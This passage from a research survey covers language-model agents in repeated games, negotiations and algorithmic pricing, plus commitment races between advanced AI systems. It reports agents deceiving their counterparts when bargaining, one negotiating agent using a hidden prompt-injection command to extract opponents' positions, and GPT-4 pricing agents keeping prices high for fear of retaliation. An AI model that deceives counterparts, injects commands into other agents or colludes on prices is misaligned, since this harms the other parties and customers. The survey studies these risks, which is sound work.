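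That study's main finding, that cooperation can depend on the scale of the payoffs, makes it harder to generalize from any of these tests. Han and colleagues ran 10,000 ten-round games with five commercial models and multiplied all the payoffs by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. Scaling the payoffs changes neither the best reply to any strategy nor the extortion factor that a player can enforce. Yet cooperation ranged from 27% to 91% for Grok 4.20 depending on the multiplier, and from 44% to 68% for GPT-5.4 Nano. Claude Haiku 4.5 varied much less, between 37% and 45%. The size of the effect also depended on the prompt's language.

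Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, found lasting differences between developers in tournaments against standard strategies. Google's models exploited cooperators and retaliated against defectors, while OpenAI's stayed cooperative even among hostile opponents and did very badly there as a result. The results of Han and colleagues suggest that the developers' models might compare differently if the same game used different numbers.

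Instructions about character are no more dependable. Han and colleagues told some agents that they were cooperative and others that they were selfish. Qwen3 235B and Grok 4.20 cooperated more when told they were selfish at every payoff scale, and all five models did so at the two smallest scales. Telling an agent to be selfish so that it will resist extortion may therefore make it more likely to give in.

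## Language-model agents that negotiate

In those tests a model chose between two moves and received a score after every round. A negotiating agent exchanges offers and arguments in ordinary language, and usually no one earns anything until there is a deal. One agent may get better terms because it is a more capable model, because of its owner's instructions, because it has information the other lacks, or because it would lose less from delay or failure. Real negotiations mix these advantages, so the most useful experiments vary one and hold the rest fixed.

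### What a more capable model gains

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models to see whether a capable agent enlarges the joint gain or takes more from a weaker partner. In each game, the agents divided a set of items, negotiated a treaty or decided together how to fund shared projects. The main measure of capability was a model's rating on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The rating reflects how much people like a model's answers in general, not its skill at negotiating.

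The size of the gain and its division need separate measures. The researchers measured the size by the agents' joint efficiency. The thesis version of *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, from April 2026, describes an index for the division that compares what agents get with a fair share. In the first two games, Nash's bargaining rule sets the fair share. In the third, which follows an idea of the economist Erik Lindahl, an agent's fair contribution to a project depends on how much it values the project. If a project costs 100 and is worth 150 to one agent and 50 to the other, their fair contributions are 75 and 25.

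Zhang and colleagues found that as capability rose, agents wasted less of the joint gain, but stronger agents also extracted more from weaker ones. For example, if Nash's rule gives two agents 50 points each, two weak models might reach a deal worth only 35 to each. If a stronger model then replaces one of them and gets 60 while its partner still gets 35, the total rises from 70 to 95, but the stronger model gets 10 points more than its fair share. Play shifted from fair to exploitative within the range of models that already existed, so upgrading one agent doesn't guarantee that both sides benefit.

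Total payoffs fell as competition increased, and under strong competition a more capable model did not always do better than a less capable one. Capability gaps did less harm in the treaty game than in the other two. But the thesis had listed the treaty game as one of the two with the clearest signs of exploitation, so the ranking of the games is less certain than the general result.

The thesis tested groups of up to ten agents. Its early results suggest that a capable agent's advantage can persist in groups of more than two and sometimes grow, because the others converge on a proposal that stands out or because coalitions form. Giving models a larger budget for reasoning did not reliably improve their deals.

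A similar gap appeared when agents traded real possessions. In *Project Deal* (2026), 69 Anthropic employees each received a $100 budget, and a Claude model interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then traded for a week on the company's messaging system without consulting them. Of four markets run in parallel, two used only Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model, and two randomly assigned each person either Opus or the much smaller Haiku 4.5. Participants carried out the trades from only one market, where agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

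In the mixed markets, people with Opus agents completed about two more deals than people with Haiku agents. Across all four markets, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, when the median price was only $12. One Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several buyers bid. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and came down to $35.

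The owners hardly noticed the difference. On a scale where 4 meant a fair deal, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred Haiku's results.

Capability is a worse guide when the two models come from different companies. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 supply-contract negotiations using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The seller makes a product for $30 a unit and the buyer resells it for $60. They have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and both get nothing if they fail.

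When two models from the same company negotiated, the stronger one did better as both seller and buyer. GPT-5.2 earned $931 on average when it sold to GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini earned $680 when it sold to GPT-5.2. The stronger model also held out longer, for 2.46 rounds compared with 2.03.

The next table shows the buyer's share of the gain when the three companies' best models met each other and copies of themselves.

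| Seller | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini 3 Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2** | 38% | 54% | 59% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 43% | 54% | 61% |
| **Qwen3-Max** | 66% | 79% | 91% |

Whichever model was selling, Qwen3-Max got the most as a buyer and GPT-5.2 the least. As a seller, GPT-5.2 got the most, and Qwen3-Max gave away more than either of the others to every buyer. Qwen3-Max seems to favour the buyer whichever side it is on. Averaged over both roles, Gemini 3 Pro did best against the other two companies' models.

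Liang and Xu can't tell which part of a company's training produces such a leaning. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) concludes that improving general capability is not enough to guarantee rational and fair outcomes.

### Warm, dominant and rigid negotiators

An owner who can't get a better model can still write better instructions. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) held a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, so differences in their results came from the prompts and from chance. Every agent negotiated with every other, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and the terms of a job offer. The chair negotiation involves only price, but the lease and job negotiations cover several issues, so both sides can gain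 by trading concessions.

The researchers used GPT-4.5 to score each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, meaning assertiveness and a focus on one's own interest. Warm agents reached deals more often. In the lease and job negotiations they also earned more points, but only because fewer of their talks failed. In talks that ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones. Dominant agents were no more likely to reach a deal, but when they did, they earned more points and the joint gain was smaller.

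These results are correlations, and people wrote their own prompts, so the warm prompts may also have differed in other ways. The agent with the best combined results had instructions to work out its goals, its limits and the other side's likely priorities before negotiating, and to keep this analysis hidden. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked near the top both for increasing the joint gain and for its own share.

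Bargaining style mattered less in Project Deal. Some employees asked their agents to bargain hard, and the items those agents sold went for about $6 more. But these employees had also named higher asking prices in their interviews, and after Anthropic adjusted for that, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Agents told to bargain hard didn't pay less as buyers either. With only 69 people, the experiment could easily miss an effect that shows up in 120,000 negotiations.

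An agent may also have a bargaining style that nobody asked for. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 216 people with language models and with a program written for the task. Three players trade coloured chips, and each proposes three trades. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone. Each player privately values every other colour at between 10 cents and $1, so two players who value a colour differently can both gain by trading it. The models and the program had the same starting positions as the people, but each group contained only one kind of player.

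The program, which the researchers call a Bayesian agent, uses the trades that other players accept and refuse to estimate how much they value their chips. It then proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself. Suppose it values blue chips at 90 cents and knows nothing yet about its two partners. If it offers 45 cents' worth of green chips for each blue one, the chance that at least one partner accepts is about 63%, and its expected gain is 28 cents per chip. Offering 70 cents raises the chance to 89% but lowers the expected gain to 18 cents. The Bayesian agent therefore makes offers that partners often refuse.

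Groups of Bayesian agents achieved 74 to 80% of the largest possible joint gain. In the version with three colours, people reached 59% and GPT-4o 62%. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for. The language models often offered several chips for one, sometimes at a loss, and other models readily accepted these offers.

In a group of identical agents, each gets back as a responder roughly what it gives away as a proposer, so generosity barely lowers its total payoff. The experiment can't show how a generous model would fare against an extractive program, though Qian and colleagues expect the program to exploit it.

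These models were also from 2024. In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), the more recent GPT-5 matched or outperformed trained business-school students on scenarios from an MBA negotiation course.

An agent at the other extreme barely concedes. *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, by Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues at the University of Michigan, studies the choice of agent as a game, which it calls a meta-game. Owners choose from nine versions of language models and some simpler programs, and the agents bargain over how to divide a set of items. The researchers estimated how each agent does against the others, then looked for equilibria in the owners' choices.

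OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o gave the best combination of total payoff and fairness and were the hardest to exploit. A rigid program called Tough exposed weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. The models made fewer blatant mistakes when the prompt included more advice on strategy.

Rigid agents don't take over completely, because two of them get nothing when they meet. Suppose the payoffs match the simplified version of Crawford's model, with rigid agents replacing the people stuck with a demand for 8 out of 10. If 60% of agents are rigid, both kinds earn 3.2 on average, so no owner gains by switching. But 36% of talks fail, and everyone earns less than the 5 they would get if all agents were flexible.

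### Private information and deception

Bargaining theory predicts that a negotiator who knows the other side's limit can take most of the gain from a deal. A seller who knows that a buyer would pay up to $2.60 for a bag of rice can insist on $2.50, while the buyer can only guess how low the seller would go.

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, tested this by having five models each bargain against a copy of itself over ten cheap goods such as rice, soap and canned tuna. Each trial randomly sets the seller's lowest acceptable price and the buyer's highest. For rice, the seller's limit is between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's is between $2.10 and $3.00. In each of up to six rounds, both agents name a price and send a message. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint between the two prices.

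When both agents knew both limits, they split the gain almost equally. When only one agent knew both, the informed agent did worse, getting between 28% and 42% of the gain, and this held for every model and in both roles. Almost all the talks ended in a deal, so the informed agents weren't losing by holding out too long. Miceli-Barone and colleagues think that the uninformed agent, with only a rough idea of the other's limit, opens with an ambitious price and the informed agent then concedes towards it.

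Honesty doesn't explain why the informed agents did badly. A separate model, GPT-5.2, read each conversation and rated honesty from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full openness to the agent's own disadvantage. Informed agents scored between 1.0 and 1.3, where 1 means misleading but technically true. In one trial, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller that would have accepted $1.29 presented $1.95 as a fair price. The uninformed agents were slightly too trusting but still did better than the informed ones.

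Knowing the other side's position did help one agent in the prompt-writing competition. The agent used a hidden command to make opposing agents reveal their bargaining positions, and it repeated the question "how am I supposed to do that?" whenever an offer fell short of those positions. No other agent claimed more value, but its opponents rated the experience among the worst in the competition, which lowered its overall ranking. The off-the-shelf models in the rice experiment had similar information without using a trick, but they had no instruction to hold out for the best price that information made possible. Information may give power only to an agent that holds out, although the effects of the information and the repeated question can't be separated in the competition.

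Training gives more direct evidence. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3 8B, to maximize its own profit as a buyer that knew both sides' price limits, against a seller that did not learn. The price moved in the buyer's favour by about 45% of the available gain. Training the seller instead moved it in the seller's favour by 35% or 47%, depending on the training method. With the method that produced the 47% shift, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money on average.

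These gains came with lower honesty scores, which fell by about 0.35 points for the trained buyer and by up to 0.72 for the trained seller. Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that bargaining for profit and deception go together, but that doesn't mean lying won the better prices. When they trained buyer and seller together, for example, the messages stayed as bland as before while the offers went past the other side's limit. Joint training also led to fewer deals, with prices that mostly favoured the seller, and in some conditions it reduced the total gain.

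In Liang and Xu's supply contracts, the buyer knows whether demand will be high or low and the seller doesn't. A buyer with high demand can benefit by pretending that it is low, because a seller who believes this will ask for a smaller payment. The buyers' reasoning showed such pretence in about 14% of the coded turns when demand was high and 1% when it was low. The buyer's share of the gain hardly depended on demand, so knowing something the seller didn't helped neither type of buyer much.

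### Patience and fallbacks

Liang and Xu also varied how much each agent lost from delay. Their prompts gave each agent a discount factor, like the δ in alternating offers, and told it the other's factor too. When the buyer's factor was 0.9 and the seller's 0.4, theory gives the buyer about 91% of the gain, but the models' buyers got 71%. With the factors reversed, theory gives the buyer 13%, but the models' buyers got 40%. The more patient side got the larger share in both cases, but the splits were closer to equal than theory predicts.

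The four factors in Liang and Xu's analysis together explain only about 15% of the variation in the buyer's share and 7% of the variation in the size of the gain. Patience accounts for 90% of the explained variation in the buyer's share, and capability for 8%. Capability accounts for 66% of the explained variation in the size of the gain, and patience for 7%. The four factors do not include the company that made the model, though that company matters a great deal in the table above.

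An agent's patience is a number in its prompt, so an owner in a hurry can send an agent that bargains as if it were patient. Liang and Xu treat this as a tool for the owner, and find that the best setting depends on the role and the model. But their agents were given each other's discount factors as facts. In a real negotiation, the other side would hear only a claim to be patient, and would have as much reason to doubt it as a buyer's claim that a price is final.

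The fallback in these contracts was always zero, so the experiment didn't measure the value of a better one. Some agents still failed to use it. In 19% of negotiations, weaker models accepted contracts that lost money for one side, although their prompts told them to refuse such contracts and refusing would have cost nothing. The rate was 36% for GPT-4o-mini and zero for the three strongest models. Most of the errors came from buyers who overestimated their revenue.

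In the rice experiment, the limits act as fallbacks because each agent could in principle trade on the open market instead. With full information, the average price was close to the midpoint between the two limits, as Nash's rule predicts. This is limited evidence for the rule, because an agent that always settled on $2.10, whatever the limits, would also average the midpoint, since the limits are spread evenly around $2.10. A direct test would change one agent's limit and check whether the price moves by half as much.

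The seller of the ruby in Project Deal had something closer to a real fallback, since it could turn to rival bidders. But Opus also opened with a higher price than Haiku, so the example can't separate the value of the rivals from the skill of the agent. The agents in the rice and supply experiments also couldn't make threats that would hurt the other side more than a refusal would.

### One deal or many

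A long exchange of offers is not a repeated game. In the supply contracts, ten rounds of talks lead to at most one payment, so neither side can make its partner's next payoff depend on the last one. A player who wants to control payoffs the way Press and Dyson describe needs a series of deals with the same partner.

Most of these experiments consist of single negotiations. The agents in the prompt-writing competition met each opponent in separate encounters, and those in the rice experiment had no memory of earlier trials. In Project Deal, agents could trade with the same person twice, but with 186 deals among 2,346 possible pairs, they had few chances to build a relationship. These studies therefore show that capability, manner, information and patience help in striking one deal, and those advantages might disappear against a partner who remembers. The competition's prompt-injection agent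 seems especially likely to lose its advantage, since the agents it exploited were so dissatisfied.

The chip game is a partial exception, because the same three players make nine proposals in a row and see every earlier one. A refusal can therefore change later offers. The Bayesian agent takes a refusal as evidence that its partners value their chips more than it thought. If both partners refuse 45 cents for a blue chip, the same calculation as before gives a next offer of about 65 cents. A partner who values the chip at 20 cents would gain 25 cents by accepting the first offer and 45 by waiting for the second, if the other partner also refuses and the agent gets another turn. None of the Bayesian agents refused an offer to get a better one, because each accepts any trade that leaves it better off.

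Businesses often deal with the same partners for years. Liang and Xu mention that Walmart uses Pactum's negotiating agents for small contracts with thousands of suppliers. Research on agents in such lasting relationships has begun. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) studies how agents can adapt to an opponent over repeated negotiations. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also tried letting agents learn from earlier deals, but found it too expensive on a large scale.

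## Competing sellers that set prices by algorithm

Two shops that sell similar goods usually don't negotiate with each other, and agreeing on prices would be illegal. But each can see the other's prices and respond to them, and many sellers now let software do this.

In a simple example, two firms have no costs, and each sells a quantity equal to 1 minus its own price plus half the rival's price. If both charge 1, they earn 0.5 each, which is the most they can earn together. A firm that charges 0.667 while its rival charges 1 earns 0.556 and leaves the rival 0.333. If both charge 0.667, they earn 0.444 each. With only these two prices available, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating means keeping the price high at the expense of customers, who aren't players in the game.

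### Reacting faster than a rival

If the firms can choose any price, a firm's best reply to a rival's price p is 0.5 + p/4. When both choose at once, their prices are best replies to each other only if both are 0.667, the competitive price in this example.

Now suppose that one firm changes its price once a week and the other responds within minutes. The slow firm knows that the fast one will answer any price p with 0.5 + p/4. It will therefore sell 1 − p + (0.5 + p/4)/2 = 1.25 − 0.875p units, and it earns most by charging 0.714. The fast firm then charges 0.679. The slow firm earns 0.446 and the fast one 0.460.

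Both prices rise because the slow firm loses fewer customers when it raises its price if the rival will follow part of the way. If the fast firm's price were fixed at 0.679, the slow firm would do better to cut its own to 0.670. But the fast firm would match part of the cut almost at once, so the slow firm does not cut. The fast firm gains more because its price always ends up slightly lower.

Brown and MacKay (2019) developed this model in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*. They treat fast software as a commitment, because a rival can count on it to react. Prices rise further when the reaction comes sooner. In the example, the slow firm charges 10/(15 − α), where α is the share of the week's sales that come after the fast firm has reacted. If α is one half, the slow firm charges 0.690.

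The slow firm has no reason to catch up. If it bought equally fast software, both prices would return to 0.667 and its profit would fall from 0.446 to 0.444. Brown and MacKay therefore expect firms to choose different speeds.

They also collected hourly prices for allergy drugs from five large American online retailers over about 18 months. Two retailers could change prices within the hour, one did so daily, and two did so only early on Sundays. In the three days after one of the weekly retailers changed a price, the fastest retailer changed its price for the same product 13% more often than usual. For identical products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers about 30% more. The higher prices at slower retailers fit the model, but those retailers' customers may also be less sensitive to price.

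### Rules that stay in place

Firms rewrite their pricing software much less often than the software changes prices, so they can also commit to rules other than a best reply. Suppose each firm charges 0.2 plus seven ninths of its rival's price. Both prices settle at 0.9 and each firm earns 0.495. Neither firm gains by switching to another rule, because 0.9 is its most profitable price against the rival's rule. Such a rule looks innocent because it ignores past prices and never punishes a rival with a sudden price cut. Brown and MacKay proved that rules this simple can support almost any pair of prices. In their simulations of firms that experimented with rules, however, prices mostly ended above the competitive level.

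*Pricing with algorithms* (2022) cites a study of German petrol stations and reports that where two stations competed, margins rose only if both adopted pricing software.

One firm can also raise prices alone if its software changes prices quickly and the firm can replace that software only slowly. Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, call this coercion. In the example, the fast firm's software charges 0.965 as long as the slow firm charges 1.063, and otherwise charges whatever is most profitable given the slow firm's price. The slow firm earns 0.446 by charging 1.063 and the same at its best alternative price, 0.714, so it loses nothing by charging 1.063. The fast firm then earns 0.546, more than its share of the largest profit the two firms could earn together.

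The fast firm has to be bound by its own pricing rule. Once the slow firm charges 1.063, the fast firm could earn 0.586 by cutting its price to 0.766, but the slow firm would not charge 1.063 again. The slow firm can also refuse to charge 1.063 without losing any profit. If it charges 0.714 instead, the fast firm's profit falls to 0.460. The rival in Brown and MacKay's model maximizes only its current profit, so unlike people playing against extortionate programs, it never holds out for a better share.

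The slow firm doesn't need to know that the software exists. Suppose the fast firm always charges ten elevenths of the slow firm's price, and the slow firm tries small price changes and keeps those that raise its profit. Because the fast firm follows every increase, the slow firm loses few customers by raising its price, and it ends up charging 0.917. The table compares the outcomes. Buyers' gain is what the goods are worth to buyers minus what they pay.

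| | Slow firm's price | Fast firm's price | Slow firm's profit | Fast firm's profit | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at once | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.889 |
| Fast firm makes its best reply | 0.714 | 0.679 | 0.446 | 0.460 | 0.850 |
| Fast firm charges 10/11 of the slow firm's price | 0.917 | 0.833 | 0.458 | 0.521 | 0.635 |
| Coercion | 1.063 | 0.965 | 0.446 | 0.546 | 0.490 |
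| Largest joint profit | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

### Payoff control when firms choose quantities

A coercive firm rewards one particular price. A zero-determinant strategy would go further and fix the relation between the two firms' profits, whatever the rival did. Ueda, Yagi and Ichinose (2025), in *Autocratic strategies in Cournot oligopoly game*, asked when a firm can do this in a market where firms choose how much to produce. In their model, the price falls as total output grows, and any firm can produce enough to push it to zero. The game never ends, and early and late profits count equally.

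Firms here lose most of the control that players have in the prisoner's dilemma. No firm can fix a rival's profit, because a rival that produces nothing earns zero and one that floods the market always loses money. Extortion fails too. Suppose a firm tries to keep its profit at three times its rival's. If the rival floods the market and loses the whole cost of its output, the firm would have to lose three times as much, but no firm can lose more than the cost of its own maximum output.

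A firm can still force its profit to equal the average profit of its rivals by switching between two outputs. One is the amount that would push the price down to cost if every firm produced it, and with it the firm never earns less than the average. The other is its maximum output, with which it never earns more. The proofs cover strategies that use only two outputs, though Ueda and colleagues expect the same limits to apply to other strategies.

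They then simulated a rival that learned to choose between the competitive output and the lower output that would maximize joint profit. It learned to produce the lower output every time, which they describe as collusion. Yet in their results customers usually pay less, because the two firms together usually produce 0.75 units, compared with 0.667 under ordinary competition. Each firm earns 0.054 instead of 0.111, which gives a profit-seeking firm little reason to use the strategy. With two learning rivals, the lower output disappeared most of the time, because the strategy controls only the rivals' average profit and each rival could still gain at the other's expense.

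### Learning to keep prices high

Firms may not have to design a pricing rule. In 2020 Calvano and colleagues found that in a simulated market, Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error how much each price earns, can learn to charge high prices and punish price cuts. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) points out that such programs need long training and that competitors can exploit them. The paper therefore tests language models, which come already trained.

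Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each agent was told to maximize long-run profit and was shown both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits. The researchers ran 21 markets with each of two prompts. One repeated the importance of profit, and the other mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually increases sales. Neither prompt mentioned cooperation or revealed that the rival was a program. Both led to prices above the competitive level, and the first brought profits close to the monopoly level. The main results also held with GPT-5.2.

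Two findings support the view that punishment sustains these prices. First, when one agent cut its price, the other tended to cut too, and the effect faded over several rounds. This alone doesn't establish a threat, because an agent that loosely copied its rival would produce much the same pattern. Second, Fish and colleagues reset a market to an earlier round, replaced one agent's written plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the market continue. The agent then set substantially higher prices. Fear of retaliation can therefore keep prices up, although only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the original plans mentioned a price war.

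*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether prices stay high when the sellers differ. The agents ran on the open model DeepSeek-R1, and the prompt set how far ahead each agent looked.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on past prices than the other | 7% |
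| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The patience results match the folk theorem, which assumes patient players. A short-sighted seller is also unlikely to punish a price cut, so its partner has less reason to keep prices high. A difference in model size had little effect, because the larger model set the high price and the smaller one followed it. So capability gaps that let one agent exploit another in a negotiation may help two sellers cooperate. Fish and colleagues found that high prices also persisted despite some differences between the firms' pricing agents, so it is unclear which differences protect customers.

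### High prices without threats

Economists often define collusion as high prices that depend on reward and punishment. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, argue that this definition is too narrow. In their basic model, customers buy from the cheaper of two sellers and will pay up to 1. The first seller sets its prices with a no-regret learning algorithm, and the second then chooses a strategy to use against that algorithm. The second seller can earn well by drawing its prices at random from a fixed distribution. These prices can't serve as a threat because they don't depend on what the rival does.

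Suppose that production costs nothing and the second seller's lottery gives a price above p with probability 0.37/p, for any p from 0.37 up to but not including 1. The price is then exactly 1 in 37% of rounds. A learner that charges p sells with probability 0.37/p, so it earns 0.37 per round on average whatever p it chooses. If the second seller tilts the lottery slightly towards high prices, the learner earns most by charging just below 1 and settles there. It sells at almost 1 in 37% of rounds, and the second seller sells at lower prices in the others. Each earns about 0.37 per round, so customers pay about 0.74 on average, although competition should have pushed the price close to zero. The paper's numerical results point to the same figure.

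The second seller can't just keep undercutting the learner, because the learner would lower its price too. The learner would do this only to earn as much as it can, as any competitor would, although its response could be called a threat.

The argument depends on one seller committing to a learning algorithm and the other planning around it. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that prices in the basic model fall to the competitive level if both sellers use algorithms that favour whichever price has the best total payoff so far. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) reports a related limit in simulated markets of ten sellers, where one learning algorithm kept prices high only if most sellers used it.

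Even when pricing algorithms eventually reach competitive prices, they can take a long time to do so. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026) shows that firms can profit by choosing algorithms that learn slowly, which delays the fall in prices. A regulator who checks only the final prices would miss this delay.

### What buyers lose

In earlier sections, moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation helped everyone in the game. Here it still helps the players, but it hurts their customers more. When the two firms in the worked example raise their price from 0.667 to 1, their joint profit rises by 0.111 and the buyers' gain falls by 0.389. The sellers get less than a third of what the buyers lose, and the rest is lost because people buy less.

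Buyers are slightly worse off under coercion than when the firms maximize their joint profit, because the slow firm's price rises above 1. The effects in real markets are probably smaller. When Brown and MacKay fitted their 2019 model to the allergy drug market, they estimated that differences in pricing technology raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%, and lowered buyers' gain by 4%.

### How authorities have responded

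Arunachaleswaran and colleagues note that courts have interpreted the Sherman Act, the main American law against price fixing, to require communication between sellers. Using software that only watches public prices may not count as communication. MacKay and Weinstein (2022) conclude that antitrust law can't solve the problem when firms don't collude, and propose regulating when and how firms set prices. In the worked example, a regulation requiring both firms to change their prices at the same times would remove the speed advantage and bring both prices back to 0.667, unless the firms also committed to rules like those above.

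The most prominent recent cases concern shared data instead. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The federal government and a group of states allege that the company used landlords' private data to push rents up, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026). RealPage settled with the federal government and argued that the settlement also ended the states' claims, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. The states disagreed, and around the start of October 2026 the court refused to dismiss the case. One landlord, LivCor, agreed to pay $7 million and stop using other landlords' private data to set rents. Renters brought their own claims, and a federal court has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to Strupp's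 *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (2026).

Keppo and colleagues think their result on unequal data supports restricting such sharing. But under a ban on private data, software could still react to public prices. The Federal Trade Commission's 2023 case against Amazon is closer to that issue. Brown and MacKay cite the commission's claim that Amazon can detect other retailers' price changes within hours for thousands of popular products and automatically reacts to them.

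Firms that use language models can't expect to blame the software. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." A firm could tell its agent not to collude, and Keppo and colleagues found that such instructions change how agents price. But in the GPT-4 markets, a few harmless-looking words in the prompt moved profits close to the monopoly level, so an authority may not be able to tell from a firm's prompt what prices will result.

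## Commitments and threats between advanced AI systems

A firm with fast pricing software can coerce a slower rival because the rival can count on the software to follow its rule. Some researchers expect future AI systems to bind themselves to far more complicated plans and to prove to the other side that they have done so. This ability would give them bargaining power that people rarely have, but it could also lead to conflicts that neither side wanted.

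### Why software might commit better than people

People find it hard to bind themselves. Schelling's house buyer needed a bet with a third party, who might agree to cancel it for a small sum. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Clifton (2020) expects AI to change how well agents can make credible commitments, whether they can modify themselves or build successors, and how well they can model each other. For example, an AI system might hand a negotiation to a successor that cannot accept less than a certain price, and let the other side inspect the successor.

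*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that software could keep promises that people can't. For example, an AI system might commit to erasing a secret after using it, a promise a person couldn't keep. But the same ability helps extortionists. Victims of ransomware, which locks up their data until they pay, have more reason to pay if they can be sure of getting the data back.

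### The Center on Long-Term Risk's model

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how the Center thinks about such negotiations. In the model, two AI systems, Alice and Bob, want the same thing, such as computing power or a say in the values of a system they will train together. Each bargains by following a program, a rule that determines what it demands and what it does if the talks fail. The program can depend on the other side's program. For example, Alice's program might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's would give in, and otherwise insist on at least half and fight if Bob refuses.

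In the first phase, the two systems choose their programs. At any moment, each can do one of three things:

- It can commit to a limit on its program, such as never accepting less than half, or to a complete program.
- It can open or close a channel through which it would learn about the other's commitments.
- It can prepare, by thinking longer or by developing better ways to commit.

Bargaining itself starts once each system knows which program the other has committed to. The systems tell each other their demands and what they will do if the talks fail. If the demands are compatible, they divide the resource accordingly. If they have committed to incompatible demands, each carries out its program, which may mean walking away or fighting.

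A system may have a good reason not to learn what the other has done. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet credibly commit to it. Bob might commit to a high demand in the meantime, expecting Alice to see it and adjust. If Alice has blocked itself from learning about Bob's commitments, they can't influence Alice, so Bob has less reason to make one. Schelling's unreachable bargainer has the same advantage. The danger is that Bob also blocks this information, and both then commit without knowing what the other has done.

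Each system may be wrong about what the other will commit to, so the model doesn't assume that they reach a Nash equilibrium. A system that has locked in a demand cannot concede later, unlike a bargainer in the war of attrition who is only pretending to be immovable. DiGiovanni assumes that all commitments are fully credible and that neither side has private information. The model also leaves out reputation and the choices of the people who build the systems.

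### The race to commit first

DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) describes two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, but that need time to verify what the other has done. The first to commit can get its 60% if the other finds out before committing. If both commit before finding out, they are locked into demands that add up to 120%.

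Suppose two systems each commit to a demand at a random moment within the same hour. Each needs six minutes to verify the other's commitment, and gives in if it verifies it before making its own. The two then lock in incompatible demands 19% of the time. Both have a reason to commit earlier, because each would rather be first. If both commit at a random moment in the first 12 minutes, this happens 75% of the time.

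Clifton calls this a commitment race and compares it to two drivers playing Chicken, with these payoffs:

| | Column swerves | Column drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Row drives on** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If Row visibly throws out the steering wheel, Column does best to swerve, and Row gets 1. If both throw out their steering wheels at the same time, they crash.

The race also discourages careful thought, because a system that takes longer to think may find that the other has already committed. Systems can also clash without being greedy. Suppose two systems are dividing 10, the first has a fallback of 4, and each has committed to fighting demands it considers unfair. The first thinks Nash's rule is fair and asks for 7, while the second thinks an equal split is fair and asks for 5. These demands add up to 12, so the systems fight even though both are sincere.

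Systems might avoid this problem by making their commitments conditional, with each demanding 60% unless it finds that the other has already locked in an incompatible demand. But DiGiovanni argues that a system might not include this exception, because an opponent that saw it could exploit it by making a high demand. A compulsory waiting period before commitments become binding would let both sides notice a clash, but they could then race over who has to back down.

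Better monitoring can help prevent dangerous commitments, but it can also encourage them. Clifton notes that a country that watches another closely may discover a doomsday device before it is finished. But in a game of chicken, a driver has more reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver can see it.

### Programs that read each other

Transparency can also make cooperation possible where it would otherwise fail. In a program game, each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before choosing a move. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player can gain by submitting a different program. Moshe Tennenholtz, who introduced the idea in 2004, showed that it allows cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

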